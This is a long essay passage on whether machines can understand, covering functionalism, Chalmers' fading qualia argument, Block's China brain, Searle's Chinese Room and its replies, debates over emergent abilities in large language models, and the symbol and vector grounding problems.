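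Unpredictability isn't enough for thought either. A device that picks words from a dictionary according to the decay of radioactive atoms is as unpredictable as anything could be, and nobody would credit it with a thought. A system can also be unpredictable in practice without being large or random. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a new number. He used this example to show that our failure to find laws governing human behaviour doesn't prove that there are none. He thought intelligent behaviour departs only slightly from the completely disciplined behaviour of ordinary computation, not enough to become random.

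Organisation is more promising, because connecting parts can produce abilities that the parts lack, while lengthening a table or making a generator noisier gains nothing comparable. A thousand thermostats in a thousand houses do nothing that one can't do. But if two thermostats in the same house are wired so that each one, while its heater is on, keeps the other's heater off, then when both rooms are cold, the heater that is running shows which room got cold first. The pair has a simple memory, which neither thermostat has alone, and only wire was added. Enough switches connected in such ways could make a computer, though none of this means that thermostats think.

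### Functionalism

Functionalists hold that the right organisation is all a mind needs. They identify a mental state by its causal relations to sensory stimulation, behaviour and other mental states (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Functionalism*, 2004). Including other mental states separates them from behaviourists. A behaviourist might define the belief that it will rain as a tendency to take an umbrella, but someone who enjoys getting wet can have the belief and leave the umbrella at home. For a functionalist, the belief leads to taking the umbrella only together with a wish to stay dry.

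A ticket machine that charges £2 and accepts only £1 coins is a simple example of states that depend on their role.

| Present state | What happens when a £1 coin goes in |
|---|---|
| Nothing paid | No ticket; the state changes to "£1 paid" |
| £1 paid | The machine prints a ticket; the state changes to "Nothing paid" |

The state "£1 paid" is whatever makes the next coin produce a ticket. It could be a gear's position or a charge in a chip. Philosophers use the term *multiple realisability* for the idea that physically different things can be in the same functional state. Early functionalists modelled the mind on a table of this kind, but with far more states and probabilities instead of fixed results.

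Hilary Putnam, the most influential of them, argued in *The nature of mental states* (1975) against the theory that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. Defenders of this theory must find one such state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and that could not occur in any creature incapable of pain. Putnam admitted that such a state might exist, since evolution independently produced very similar eyes in octopuses and mammals. But the theory is supposed to cover every mental state, so a single exception would refute it. Hunger would be an exception if its chemistry differed between an octopus and a dog. Hungry animals do share, roughly, how their hunger arises, what it makes them do and what ends it.

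Putnam thought that only some kinds of organisation would do. He pointed out that everything has a table of states under some description, so having one is trivial. A creature that can feel pain needs something like an ordering of preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that signal damage to its body. A hurricane is very complicated but has none of these.

In the proof case, a functionalist would ask whether the program has a state that plays the role of noticing the gap. Reading a division by a − b should cause this state unless an earlier line rules out a = b. Together with an aim of helping the user, the state should cause a warning. It should also stop the program from relying on the lines after line six, and go away if the user adds the missing condition. A program could produce the right warning without having any such state.

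### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Putnam's argument makes it plausible that different animals can share a mental state. It's a bigger step to say that a silicon chip could, and David Chalmers has given the best-known argument for taking it. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines a system's functional organisation by its number of components, the possible states of each, and the way each state depends on earlier states and on input from outside. The description has to be detailed enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, Chalmers thinks, describing it neuron by neuron is probably enough. The argument is about conscious experience and goes as follows:

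1. Suppose that a silicon copy of your brain, with the same organisation, would have no experience at all.
2. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to the same signals in the same way. They go on to its neighbours, and continue until no neurons are left. Your organisation never changes, so neither does your behaviour.
3. You had experiences at the start and, by supposition, have none at the end. They must have either vanished at a single replacement or faded gradually.
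4. If they vanished at a single replacement, surgeons could switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping one neuron. No known law of nature has a break like that.
5. If they faded, there is someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe sits at a basketball game and remarks on the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing only a tepid pink. He reasons as well as you do, but is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
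6. Since both outcomes are very unlikely, the copy probably would have experiences.

John Searle imagined the halfway stage differently. The patient realises with horror that he is going blind and tries to say so, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could account for the horror. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, and Searle would hardly attribute the new belief that he is going blind to the chips. The patient can't have acquired that belief unless beliefs can change independently of everything that happens in the brain.

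This reply matters for understanding, even if understanding doesn't require experience. If the surgeons operated on a mathematician who had just found the gap in line six, she could at every stage explain the gap, recognise it in a different proof and say what would repair it. Someone who claims that her understanding faded has to say what she lost, which is harder than it was for the colour of a uniform.

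A sceptic can object that the surgeons chose the chips so that Joe would go on saying the same things. His reports would be the same whether or not his experience had faded, so they are no evidence that it hadn't. That is correct, and anyone who already believes that experience depends on biology may be willing to accept that Joe is mistaken. Chalmers offers the argument as a reason to find such a mistake implausible, not as a proof. A second version has a consequence that is harder to accept. Surgeons install a silicon duplicate of up to a tenth of your brain, with a switch between the two circuits. If the material made a large enough difference, flipping the switch would turn your experience of an apple from red to blue and back, and you wouldn't notice even if you were paying full attention.

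Chalmers argues only that *if* a silicon system has a brain's organisation, it has the brain's experiences. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that this leaves open whether any such system can exist, since the laws of nature may allow only neurons and similar cells to have the required organisation. Language models are even further from meeting the condition, because nobody built them to copy a brain neuron by neuron. So the argument removes one objection to machine understanding, that chips are made of the wrong stuff, but gives no reason to think that any existing program understands.

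### A mind made of people

Chalmers was partly answering an example by Ned Block that suggests the opposite conclusion. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block imagines an artificial body whose brain is the population of China, then about a billion people. Each person has a radio and one simple instruction. For example, if satellites overhead display G and a certain input arrives, the person sends a certain output to the body and changes the letter to M. Together the instructions form a table that describes you. For an hour, the body behaves as you would.

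The system has your organisation because of how it would respond to any input, not only because of what it does in that hour. A film that perfectly shows an hour of your life lacks your organisation because it can't respond to other inputs. Since the system does have your organisation, functionalism implies that it should have your mental states. But Block doubts that any being besides the billion people feels pain when the body stubs its toe, and so do most people who hear the example.

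Block considers the objection that a billion people with radios would be far too slow. He answers by imagining intelligent beings who live so slowly that we could follow their conversations only in time-lapse films. Their slowness would be no reason to deny that they have minds.

One of several functionalist replies is that Putnam's theory already excluded creatures whose parts have the kind of organisation needed for pain, so that a swarm of bees wouldn't count as a single creature in pain. Block calls this rule ad hoc, and it does look that way. A rule that excludes only things whose parts are *all* sentient doesn't exclude the China brain, which has a mechanical body, while one that excludes anything with a sentient part wrongly implies that a pregnant woman can't feel pain.

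Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that the system would need too many people for anyone to have reliable intuitions about it. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports their estimate of at least 10^30,000,000. A table can get that big because it needs an entry for every combined state of the system's parts, and a hundred million parts that can each be on or off have 2^100,000,000 combined states, or about 10^30,000,000. But Block could instead give each person the job of one neuron. That would take about 10¹¹ people, roughly twelve times the present world population, and the result would seem no more like a mind than before.

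The better reply is that the intuition is weak evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry reports suggestions that we are prejudiced against things with unfamiliar shapes, slow reactions or parts spread over a large area. Chalmers argues that it is just as hard to see how 10¹¹ neurons could produce experience, yet they do. The replacement argument applies here too, since surgeons could replace each neuron with a person and a radio instead of a chip. Block agrees that such intuitions are fallible and says he won't rest his case on this one.

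Block's doubt is also strongest about feelings. Suppose the body spends its hour on the algebra proof, circles line six and answers questions about it. None of the billion people needs to know any algebra. It's odd to say that the system as a whole understands the proof, but not as odd as saying that it has a headache. We already say that a company knows how to build an airliner when no single employee does. The China brain is therefore a more serious problem for a functionalist account of pain than for one of understanding.

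### Simulated and synthetic

Someone might object that a program that copied the organisation of a mind would still be only a simulation. The philosopher John Haugeland answered this in the 1980s with a comparison to diamonds. A simulated diamond, made of glass or cubic zirconia for instance, only looks like a diamond, while a synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a laboratory. The word "artificial" in "artificial intelligence" leaves open whether a thinking machine would be like the simulated diamond or the synthetic one.

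Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that the field aims at synthetic intelligence. A program that composes in the style of Bach really does write music, good or bad, and a program for arithmetic really does arithmetic, but a flight simulator doesn't fly. The analogy with synthetic diamonds, which are real diamonds, doesn't settle whether understanding is more like arithmetic or more like flying. It also creates a small difficulty for functionalists. The atoms in a silicon crystal have the same arrangement as those in a diamond, but the crystal isn't a diamond, because diamonds have to be carbon. Functionalists must hold that minds differ from diamonds in this respect and that the right arrangement is enough for a mind.

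### Do abilities appear suddenly in large models?

Language models seemed to provide some evidence for a critical size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On such tasks, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain scale, then do much better. Van Duijn and colleagues mention multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples.

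In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps may come from how researchers score the answers. If a correct answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right independently with probability p, then it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
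| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If researchers count only perfect answers, a model whose accuracy on each token rises from 50 to 70 per cent hardly seems to improve, and its later progress looks like a sudden leap. Measuring the probability of each token shows a smooth improvement instead. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the same pattern in actual results.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) also cautions that a fast but smooth rise in performance can look like a jump if researchers test only five models of widely different sizes, because no model falls on the steep part of the curve. The study tested more models on four tasks that others had labelled emergent. Its forecasts often correctly predicted where performance would start to rise sharply, even when they were based on models that did only slightly better than chance.

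*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that some jumps remain even under a different measure. Training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without it, so the average over many runs can rise gradually even though single runs don't. The survey also describes abrupt reorganisations inside networks. In addition, a strict measure is sometimes the right one. A proof with nine good steps and one division by zero is invalid, so for someone who needs a valid proof the leap in the table is real, even though the skill behind it grew smoothly.

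The dispute undermines the idea that abilities appear unpredictably in large models, but it is much less informative about minds. A sudden change need not produce a mind, as when water freezes, and understanding can develop gradually, as when children come to understand arithmetic over several years. Smooth growth in one quantity is also compatible with a critical size. In Turing's pile, k can rise from 0.99 to 1.01 while the reaction changes from one that dies out to one that runs away. A functionalist would be more interested in the reorganisations inside the network, especially if a model switched from storing separate answers, like the table of products, to using a general method, like the child who knows long multiplication.

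## The view that no program understands: the Chinese Room

John Searle would not have taken a program's switch from storing answers to using a general method as evidence of understanding, because a person could carry out either procedure by hand without knowing what it was for. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) bases the best-known argument against machine understanding on this point. Searle suggested testing any theory of the mind by imagining that your own mind worked as the theory says.

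Searle's immediate target was the work of Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, is served a burned one, and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although that isn't in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the story.

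### The man in the room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules identify characters only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand back in response to which others. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call the characters he hands back "answers" and the rules "the program". In time the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

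The people outside also send him stories and questions in English. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English stories. In answering the Chinese questions, he does everything that a computer running the program would do. Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* describes several forerunners of Searle's argument. Gottfried Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until someone could walk into it as if into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained a perception. In "The Game", a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. They learn the next day that they have translated a sentence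 from Portuguese into Russian. The main character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking. Searle's story has an advantage over the mill because the man in the room can tell us whether he understands, while Leibniz's visitor has to look for understanding without knowing what it would look like.

### What the argument is meant to prove

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, put the argument in the form of numbered premises:

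1. Computer programs are formal, or *syntactic*. Their rules deal with symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents, or *semantics*. A thought about an election is about that election.
3. Syntax by itself is not the same thing as semantics, and is not sufficient for it.
4. Therefore programs are not the same thing as minds, and are not sufficient for them.

The room is meant to support premise 3. The argument's conclusion contradicts what Searle called *strong AI*, the claim that having a mind consists in running the right program with the right inputs and outputs. If strong AI is true, anything that runs the program must have a mind, even a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills. Searle had no objection to *weak AI*, which uses computer models to study the mind as meteorologists use them to study the weather.

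Searle accepted that machines can think, since brains are machines and they think. He said an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too, and Martians might think with a different chemistry. He regarded the possibility of building a thinking machine as "up for grabs". He argued that brains cause minds, so anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's, just as an electric motor needs enough power to drive a car as fast as a petrol engine does. A computer might conceivably have such powers, but it wouldn't have them just because of its program.

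Searle's argument sets no limit on what programs can *do*, since the room is assumed to pass Turing's test. It is therefore awkward to use in everyday disputes about language models, because neither a model's mistakes nor its successes are evidence for or against it.

### The systems reply and the virtual mind

Most critics agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese. According to the systems reply, he is only part of a system that does. He does the job of a computer's processor, and the system also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of characters. Similarly, an English speaker understands English even though no single neuron in their head does.

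Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word refers to hamburgers. He added that if having a program that connects inputs with outputs is enough for understanding, we may have to say that his stomach understands too, because we can also describe a stomach as processing information.

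Memorising the rules doesn't defeat the systems reply, because something inside a person can do what the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland's example is that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them on paper. So the man's ignorance doesn't prove that nothing in him understands Chinese. The comparison with a stomach is also weak, since a stomach can't give sensible answers to new questions about a restaurant. But Searle was right that the systems reply offers no reason to believe that the system understands, apart from its good answers, and the dispute is about whether those are enough. The reply therefore exposes a gap in his argument without showing that his conclusion is false.

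Marvin Minsky and others offered a more careful version, the virtual mind reply. They suggested that the running program might create a new mind, distinct from both Searle and the room, much as a games console can create several characters with different abilities. David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Chinese Room, supports this with personal questions. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't be true of Searle. If the same program also answered in Korean, and those answers showed different memories and no knowledge of Chinese, there would seem to be two people in the room, neither of whom could be Searle.

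Searle had considered a similar idea in 1980, that the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But that describes the Chinese subsystem as the man sees it, and critics deny that his view settles whether it understands. Cole has a good case that if the program creates any understanding, it needn't belong to Searle, but a much weaker case that it creates any. Hamlet's memories and opinions also differ from those of Shakespeare and the actor, but performing the play doesn't create another mind.

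### Robots and simulated brains

Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen or eaten one. Defenders of the robot reply therefore propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can connect its words with things. In response, Searle again imagines himself in the computer's place. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to handle. He also points out that the reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding.

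Many critics willingly give that up. They object instead to Searle's use of the man, whose ignorance is no better a guide to the robot's mind than it was to the room's. Cole remarks that if the robot rampaged through Tokyo while the man followed his rules, the man would not be guilty of anything, because he didn't do it. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of computational theories of mind, argued that Searle had shown at most that a man with a rule book is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, not that every link would fail. Finding one that would work is the problem of symbol grounding.

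The brain simulator reply replaces Schank's scripts with a program that copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story. Searle imagines a man turning taps in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, until a Chinese answer comes out. He finds it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

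His case is at its weakest here. The original story relied on what the man could tell us about himself, but this one relies on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything, much like Leibniz's mill. That intuition also conflicts with the neuron replacement argument, which makes it hard to say what someone would lose if chips replaced their neurons. Copeland finds a further mistake in how Searle extends the argument to neural networks. Searle reasons that because a man could simulate the network without understanding Chinese, the network doesn't understand it either. By the same reasoning, if a man could simulate a Chinese speaker's brain without understanding Chinese, the speaker wouldn't understand it either. Searle can reply that a brain has more than its pattern of activity, but then he needs another reason to think that an artificial network lacks whatever the extra ingredient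 is.

### Other minds

Critics of Searle also cited Turing's polite convention that everybody thinks, arguing that it should cover a machine that behaves as well as people do. Searle briefly dismissed this reply, saying that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He agreed that we could not resist attributing a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, but only until we learned that a formal program explained everything it did.

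This distinction is sound. Smoke is evidence of fire without being fire, and we stop inferring fire when we find a smoke machine because we already know that smoke machines work without fire. Finding a program inside the robot would have the same effect only if we already knew that programs work without understanding, so Searle's answer succeeds only if his main argument does.

Cole also objects that if creatures without understanding could behave exactly as we do, natural selection could not have favoured those that understood, because it acts only on behaviour. If both kinds of creature could have evolved, it would be puzzling that we understand. But understanding may have been the only way for an animal's brain to produce such flexible behaviour, even if other systems can produce it without understanding. Similarly, birds evolved flapping wings, although propellers can also power flight.

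### Slowness and scale

Daniel Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a story designed to produce a particular reaction. He also objected that the room is too slow. A creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond isn't intelligent, he argued, however complex it may be. This is a reasonable point about practical intelligence, but Searle was writing about understanding. Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, denied that extreme slowness rules out thought, and Block's example of slow-living beings supports him.

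*Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) makes a stronger argument from slowness. James Clerk Maxwell suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine an opponent who moves a magnet up and down in a dark room, sees no light and declares the theory refuted. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but it moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for anyone to see them. Similarly, the man's manipulation of symbols may seem to have nothing to do with understanding even if understanding consists of such operations at a suitable scale and speed.

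The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but objected that his story can't establish premise 3, which no believer in strong AI would grant. To cover neural networks, Searle had moved the story to a "Chinese gym", which is similar to Block's China brain but smaller, and in which nobody knows any Chinese. The Churchlands thought he had badly underestimated how many people this would take. They calculated that a fair copy of a brain would need 10¹⁴ people, because a brain has 10¹¹ neurons with about a thousand connections each. That is the population of more than 10,000 Earths, and they saw no reason to assume that such a large system couldn't think.

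Searle replied that the comparison with light fails because formal symbols, unlike electromagnetic waves, have no physical effects. He could decide to treat the characters in his room as chess moves, and a passer-by could treat them as stock market predictions, so nothing in the symbols themselves makes them Chinese. He considered premise 3 a logical truth.

Searle was right about symbols in a book, but a *running* program is a physical process in which each state causes the next. David Chalmers made the point with a parody of Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. Searle accepted that any real computer has physical effects, such as giving off heat, but said that these can't support strong AI, because hardware is irrelevant on that view. But a silicon computer and a beer-can computer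 that run the same program have the same pattern of causes and effects, including what each *would* do if the input were different. Searle's reply overlooks this pattern, which is neither the abstract symbols nor the particular hardware, and which functionalists believe is what matters. Searle may be right that no such pattern is enough for meaning, but that is a substantial claim about minds and needs more support than logic alone.

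### A room for a language model

Searle's rule book resembles the programs that Schank's team wrote by hand. Suppose the man were instead running a language model with 100 billion weights, about a quarter as many as LLaMa-3.1-405B. Most of the rule book would be a list of numbers, which would fill 200 million pages at 500 to a page. The instructions for using them would be short. The man would do the network's multiplying and adding by hand, roll dice to choose the next token, write it down and start again.

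Each weight requires about two calculations per token, one multiplication and one addition, so the whole model requires 2 × 10¹¹ per token. At one calculation a second, without breaks, the man would need about 6,300 years to produce a single token. A reply of 100 tokens would take him 630,000 years, roughly twice as long as our species has existed.

In one respect this strengthens Searle's intuition, because we can be even more certain that the man in the new room doesn't understand the conversation. The man in the original room works with Chinese characters all day and might begin to notice patterns, but the man in the new one hardly ever sees a character and spends nearly all his time multiplying decimals. He couldn't tell whether he was discussing a hamburger or translating a poem, and no page of his rule book is about restaurants.

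But we can now infer much less about the system from his ignorance. A man who did these sums for eighty years would complete just over 1 per cent of the work for a single token, so producing that fragment of a word would take about eighty men, working one after another. It would be strange to ask whether any of them understood the conversation. Searle's answer to the systems reply is also much harder to use, because the man would have to memorise 100 billion numbers, and nobody has reliable intuitions about what a person with such a memory would understand.

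Churchland and Churchland thought that trained networks escape the argument because they transform one set of numbers into another and don't apply rules to symbols. Searle answered that one man working step by step can carry out any computation that a network does in parallel. He was right about this, and the man's arithmetic is as formal as the old rules were. But we can now take less for granted about the rule book. Schank's team knew what was in their scripts because they had written them. Nobody can tell by reading 100 billion weights whether together they produce states that stand for hamburgers, so it is much less obvious that the network has no such states.

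### Biological naturalism

Searle's own theory, *biological naturalism*, is that processes in the brain cause mental states, which are themselves features of the brain. He compared thinking to digestion and photosynthesis. In one of his examples, at least some kinds of thirst come from neurons firing in the hypothalamus under the influence of the hormone angiotensin II. A computer model of this process could be accurate down to the last synapse, but he thought it would no more be thirsty than a model of a stomach could digest a pizza. He accused believers in strong AI of a hidden dualism, because they treat the mind as independent of the physical stuff that produces it. Functionalists can answer that a mind always needs a physical system, though not a particular kind.

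The theory's main weakness is that it leaves open *which* of the brain's causal powers produce understanding. Churchland and Churchland point out that an artificial mind presumably wouldn't need all of them, just as an aircraft doesn't need all the abilities of a bird. They describe a silicon retina, built by Carver Mead and colleagues, that responded to real light much as a cat's retina does. It contained no neurochemicals, so at least this part of a nervous system's work doesn't require them. The Churchlands admit that the device doesn't see anything.

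Searle could accept this result, since he never ruled out silicon. His theory is less restrictive than its name suggests. Under it, an artificial brain with the right effects could understand, but running a program is not what gives a brain those effects. Showing that only living things can understand would require a further argument.

### Does understanding need consciousness?

The 1980 paper was about understanding and intentionality, but Searle later said the argument was also about consciousness. In his view, original intentionality depends on consciousness, but a belief doesn't have to be conscious all the time. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is in France, because she could bring the belief to mind when she woke up. On this view, a system that could never be conscious could not mean anything by its words.

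The Chinese Room doesn't support the view that understanding requires consciousness. The man in the room is conscious and still doesn't understand Chinese, so consciousness in general can't be what he lacks. He may lack the particular experience of grasping a Chinese sentence, but he also can't say what any of the characters refer to, follow a Chinese recipe or order from a Chinese menu. Those failures are enough to explain why we say he doesn't understand, whatever his experience is like.

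The feeling of understanding is also unreliable evidence that someone understands. Students often feel they have understood a proof and then find they can't do the next exercise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary case in which someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you correctly answer 12, but you consciously experience hearing a question about 10 and 14. It would be odd to say you understood only the question you seemed to hear, when you answered the other one. Dennett thinks Searle confused having meaning with being conscious of having it.

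Searle's supporters can reply that these cases concern particular feelings, while his claim is about having a point of view at all. They may say that words mean something only *to* someone, and that without consciousness there is no such person. The philosopher Terence Horgan defended a similar position in 2013. It is consistent, and no behavioural test could refute it, but this also makes it hard to support. If a being without experience could explain a proof, apply it to new cases and correct its own mistakes, we would need a reason other than its lack of experience to say that it didn't understand the proof. The claim that understanding requires consciousness therefore needs an argument that the Chinese Room doesn't provide.

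Among recent writers on language models, Lin is closest to Searle on this point. By contrast, Grzankowski and colleagues, as well as Cappelen and Dever, are willing to attribute beliefs to the models without first settling whether the models are conscious.

Asking a model whether it understands doesn't help settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT said it understood English words, then agreed a few questions later that Searle's argument applied to it and that it didn't truly understand meaning. Both answers could just reflect what people have written.

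### The proof in the room

Suppose the people outside send the flawed algebra proof into the room. They have to write it in code, because the man might notice the division by zero if he saw a − b in ordinary notation. He follows his rules and hands out a reply, also in code, which says that line six is invalid unless a and b differ.

Searle would accept that the reply is correct but deny that anything in the room had noticed a mistake. In 1980 he discussed a simpler case, a computer that prints "4" when someone types in 2 plus 2, and said that it has no idea that "4" means 4 or that it means anything at all. In the same way, the program would have no idea that its symbol for zero means zero, and the user would discover the gap, using the program as an instrument.

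This is harder to accept for zero than for hamburgers. The man in the original room has never connected the Chinese word for hamburger with anything he has seen or tasted, but nobody has seen or tasted zero. Much of what a student knows about zero is how it behaves. Adding it changes nothing, multiplying by it gives zero, and dividing by it is not allowed. If a program used its symbol for zero according to these rules and could explain why each one holds, it would be hard to say what the student knew about zero that the program didn't. Searle insisted that a computer merely simulates thinking about arithmetic, just as it would merely simulate anguish. The comparison is much less persuasive here, because anguish is a feeling and knowing that you can't divide by zero is not.

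Among Searle's critics, a defender of the systems reply would say that the whole room found the gap, and a defender of the virtual mind reply would say that someone other than the man did. Dennett would want to know whether the system could do as well with other proofs, and quickly enough to be useful. The Churchlands, who also rejected Turing's test as sufficient, would want to know how the network arrived at its reply. Searle would consider that investigation irrelevant unless it revealed something about the chips beyond the program they were running.

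## Whether a machine's words and inner states are about anything

A student can learn much of what there is to know about zero from the rules for using it. Paris is harder because it is a city, and rules that relate the word "Paris" only to other words don't seem to connect it to that city. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. He imagined a learner who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Under the characters for "Paris", the learner might find the characters for "capital of France", and under "France" the characters for "the country whose capital is Paris". However many entries the learner looks up, they find only more characters they don't understand.

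Searle used his Chinese Room argument to ask whether a machine understands. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad, who built on the argument, asked instead how a symbol inside the machine could have original, not just derived, intentionality, whether or not the machine understands anything. Harnad was also more hopeful than Searle. He thought the problem affected only programs that handle symbols by explicit rules, and he suggested connecting their symbols to neural networks that sort sensory input.

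Language models are neural networks, but they face the same problem as someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. A model turns each token into a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and training moves the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts closer together, so "Paris" ends up near "Rome" and "Lyon". These numbers are less arbitrary than Chinese characters are to the learner, since they reflect how people use the words. But they still seem to relate words only to other words, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the *vector* grounding problem.

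It doesn't help that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different things.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "Paris" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | The city itself |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements, such as the look of the Eiffel Tower |
| Relational | Other words, such as "capital" and "France" |
| Communicative | What the other speaker means, as when two people check that neither is talking about Paris, Texas |
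| Epistemic | An entry in a database |

Only referential grounding connects the word "Paris" to the city itself. A stored image, a related word and a database entry are all representations, so what makes *them* about Paris still needs explaining. Harnad's own sensorimotor solution has this gap, because an image of the Eiffel Tower may resemble the tower, but it resembles the half-size replica in Las Vegas just as well.

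### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They illustrate this with a story about an octopus:

1. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable.
2. An extremely intelligent octopus, which knows no English, taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which.
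3. The octopus cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself, using the patterns it has found.
4. All it has ever had is the signals. It has had no access to the things the castaways talk about, or to what they meant to get across.
5. So it doesn't know what the signals mean, and a language model is in the same position.

Suppose one of the castaways grew up in Paris and often complains about the rain there. The octopus could send back a sympathetic remark about wet springs in Paris without knowing that it had mentioned a city.

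The argument depends on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation between expressions and *communicative intent*, which is what a speaker uses the expressions to convey. Step 5 seems to follow because the cable carries signals, not intentions. But people don't receive one another's intentions directly either. They infer them from words and circumstances, so step 5 needs a further argument that nobody could infer them from a vast number of words alone.

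Bender and Koller expected the castaways to be able to detect the octopus. If one of them asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would have no sensible answer, because it has never perceived such things. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and they retell the story with an octopus that the castaways might never detect. This keeps a model's good answers from refuting the argument, but it also means that nothing a model does could be evidence for or against it, as with the Chinese Room.

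Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that form and meaning are so separate. People tend to report events in the order in which they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered", and words for closely related things tend to occur together. Text therefore contains information about the world, and researchers could estimate the coordinates of cities better than by chance from the inner states of even fairly early language models. The octopus might infer from enough telegrams that Paris has a river, a tower and a lot of rain. It would still need something that ties all this to Paris rather than to another place with the same layout. Philosophers have several theories about what ties people's words to things, and these theories lead to different conclusions about machines.

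### Names handed down

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a name refers to something because of the name's history. Somebody first gave Paris its name, other people learned the name from them, and it was passed on to speakers today. A speaker can refer to Paris without having visited it or knowing much about it. Someone who says that Paris is the capital of Belgium has said something false about Paris, even though the description fits Brussels.

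In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this to language models, as Millière and Buckner report in their survey. The people who wrote a model's training text stood at the ends of such chains. If the model counts as a member of their linguistic community, the word "Paris" in its output can refer to Paris too. The model would then differ from the ant in one of Putnam's examples, whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. A model prints "Paris" because people wrote about Paris, but if an ant's track spelled "Paris", only chance would connect it to the city, so the ant would not have mentioned Paris.

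But Kripke required a person who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If a woman hears the name "Paris", likes it and gives it to her cat, she has started a new chain. It is unclear whether a model can have the intention Kripke required. Steffen Koch answers that a model's design serves the same purpose, because developers build it to reproduce the patterns in its training text, and this keeps its use of names in line with past use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement. She argues from cases of involuntary reference, and from what young children can do with language, that mechanical repetition is enough to pass a name on.

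Koch's answer explains how a model stays in line with past use in general, but "Paris" belongs to several chains. It also names a Trojan prince and a town in Texas, and the training text includes all three uses. A speaker's intention settles which one they mean. In a model's output, the neighbouring words usually settle it, as in "Paris carried off Helen". Where they don't, there may be no fact about which Paris the sentence is about. We could ask the model, but it would generate a new answer, which needn't report anything already settled.

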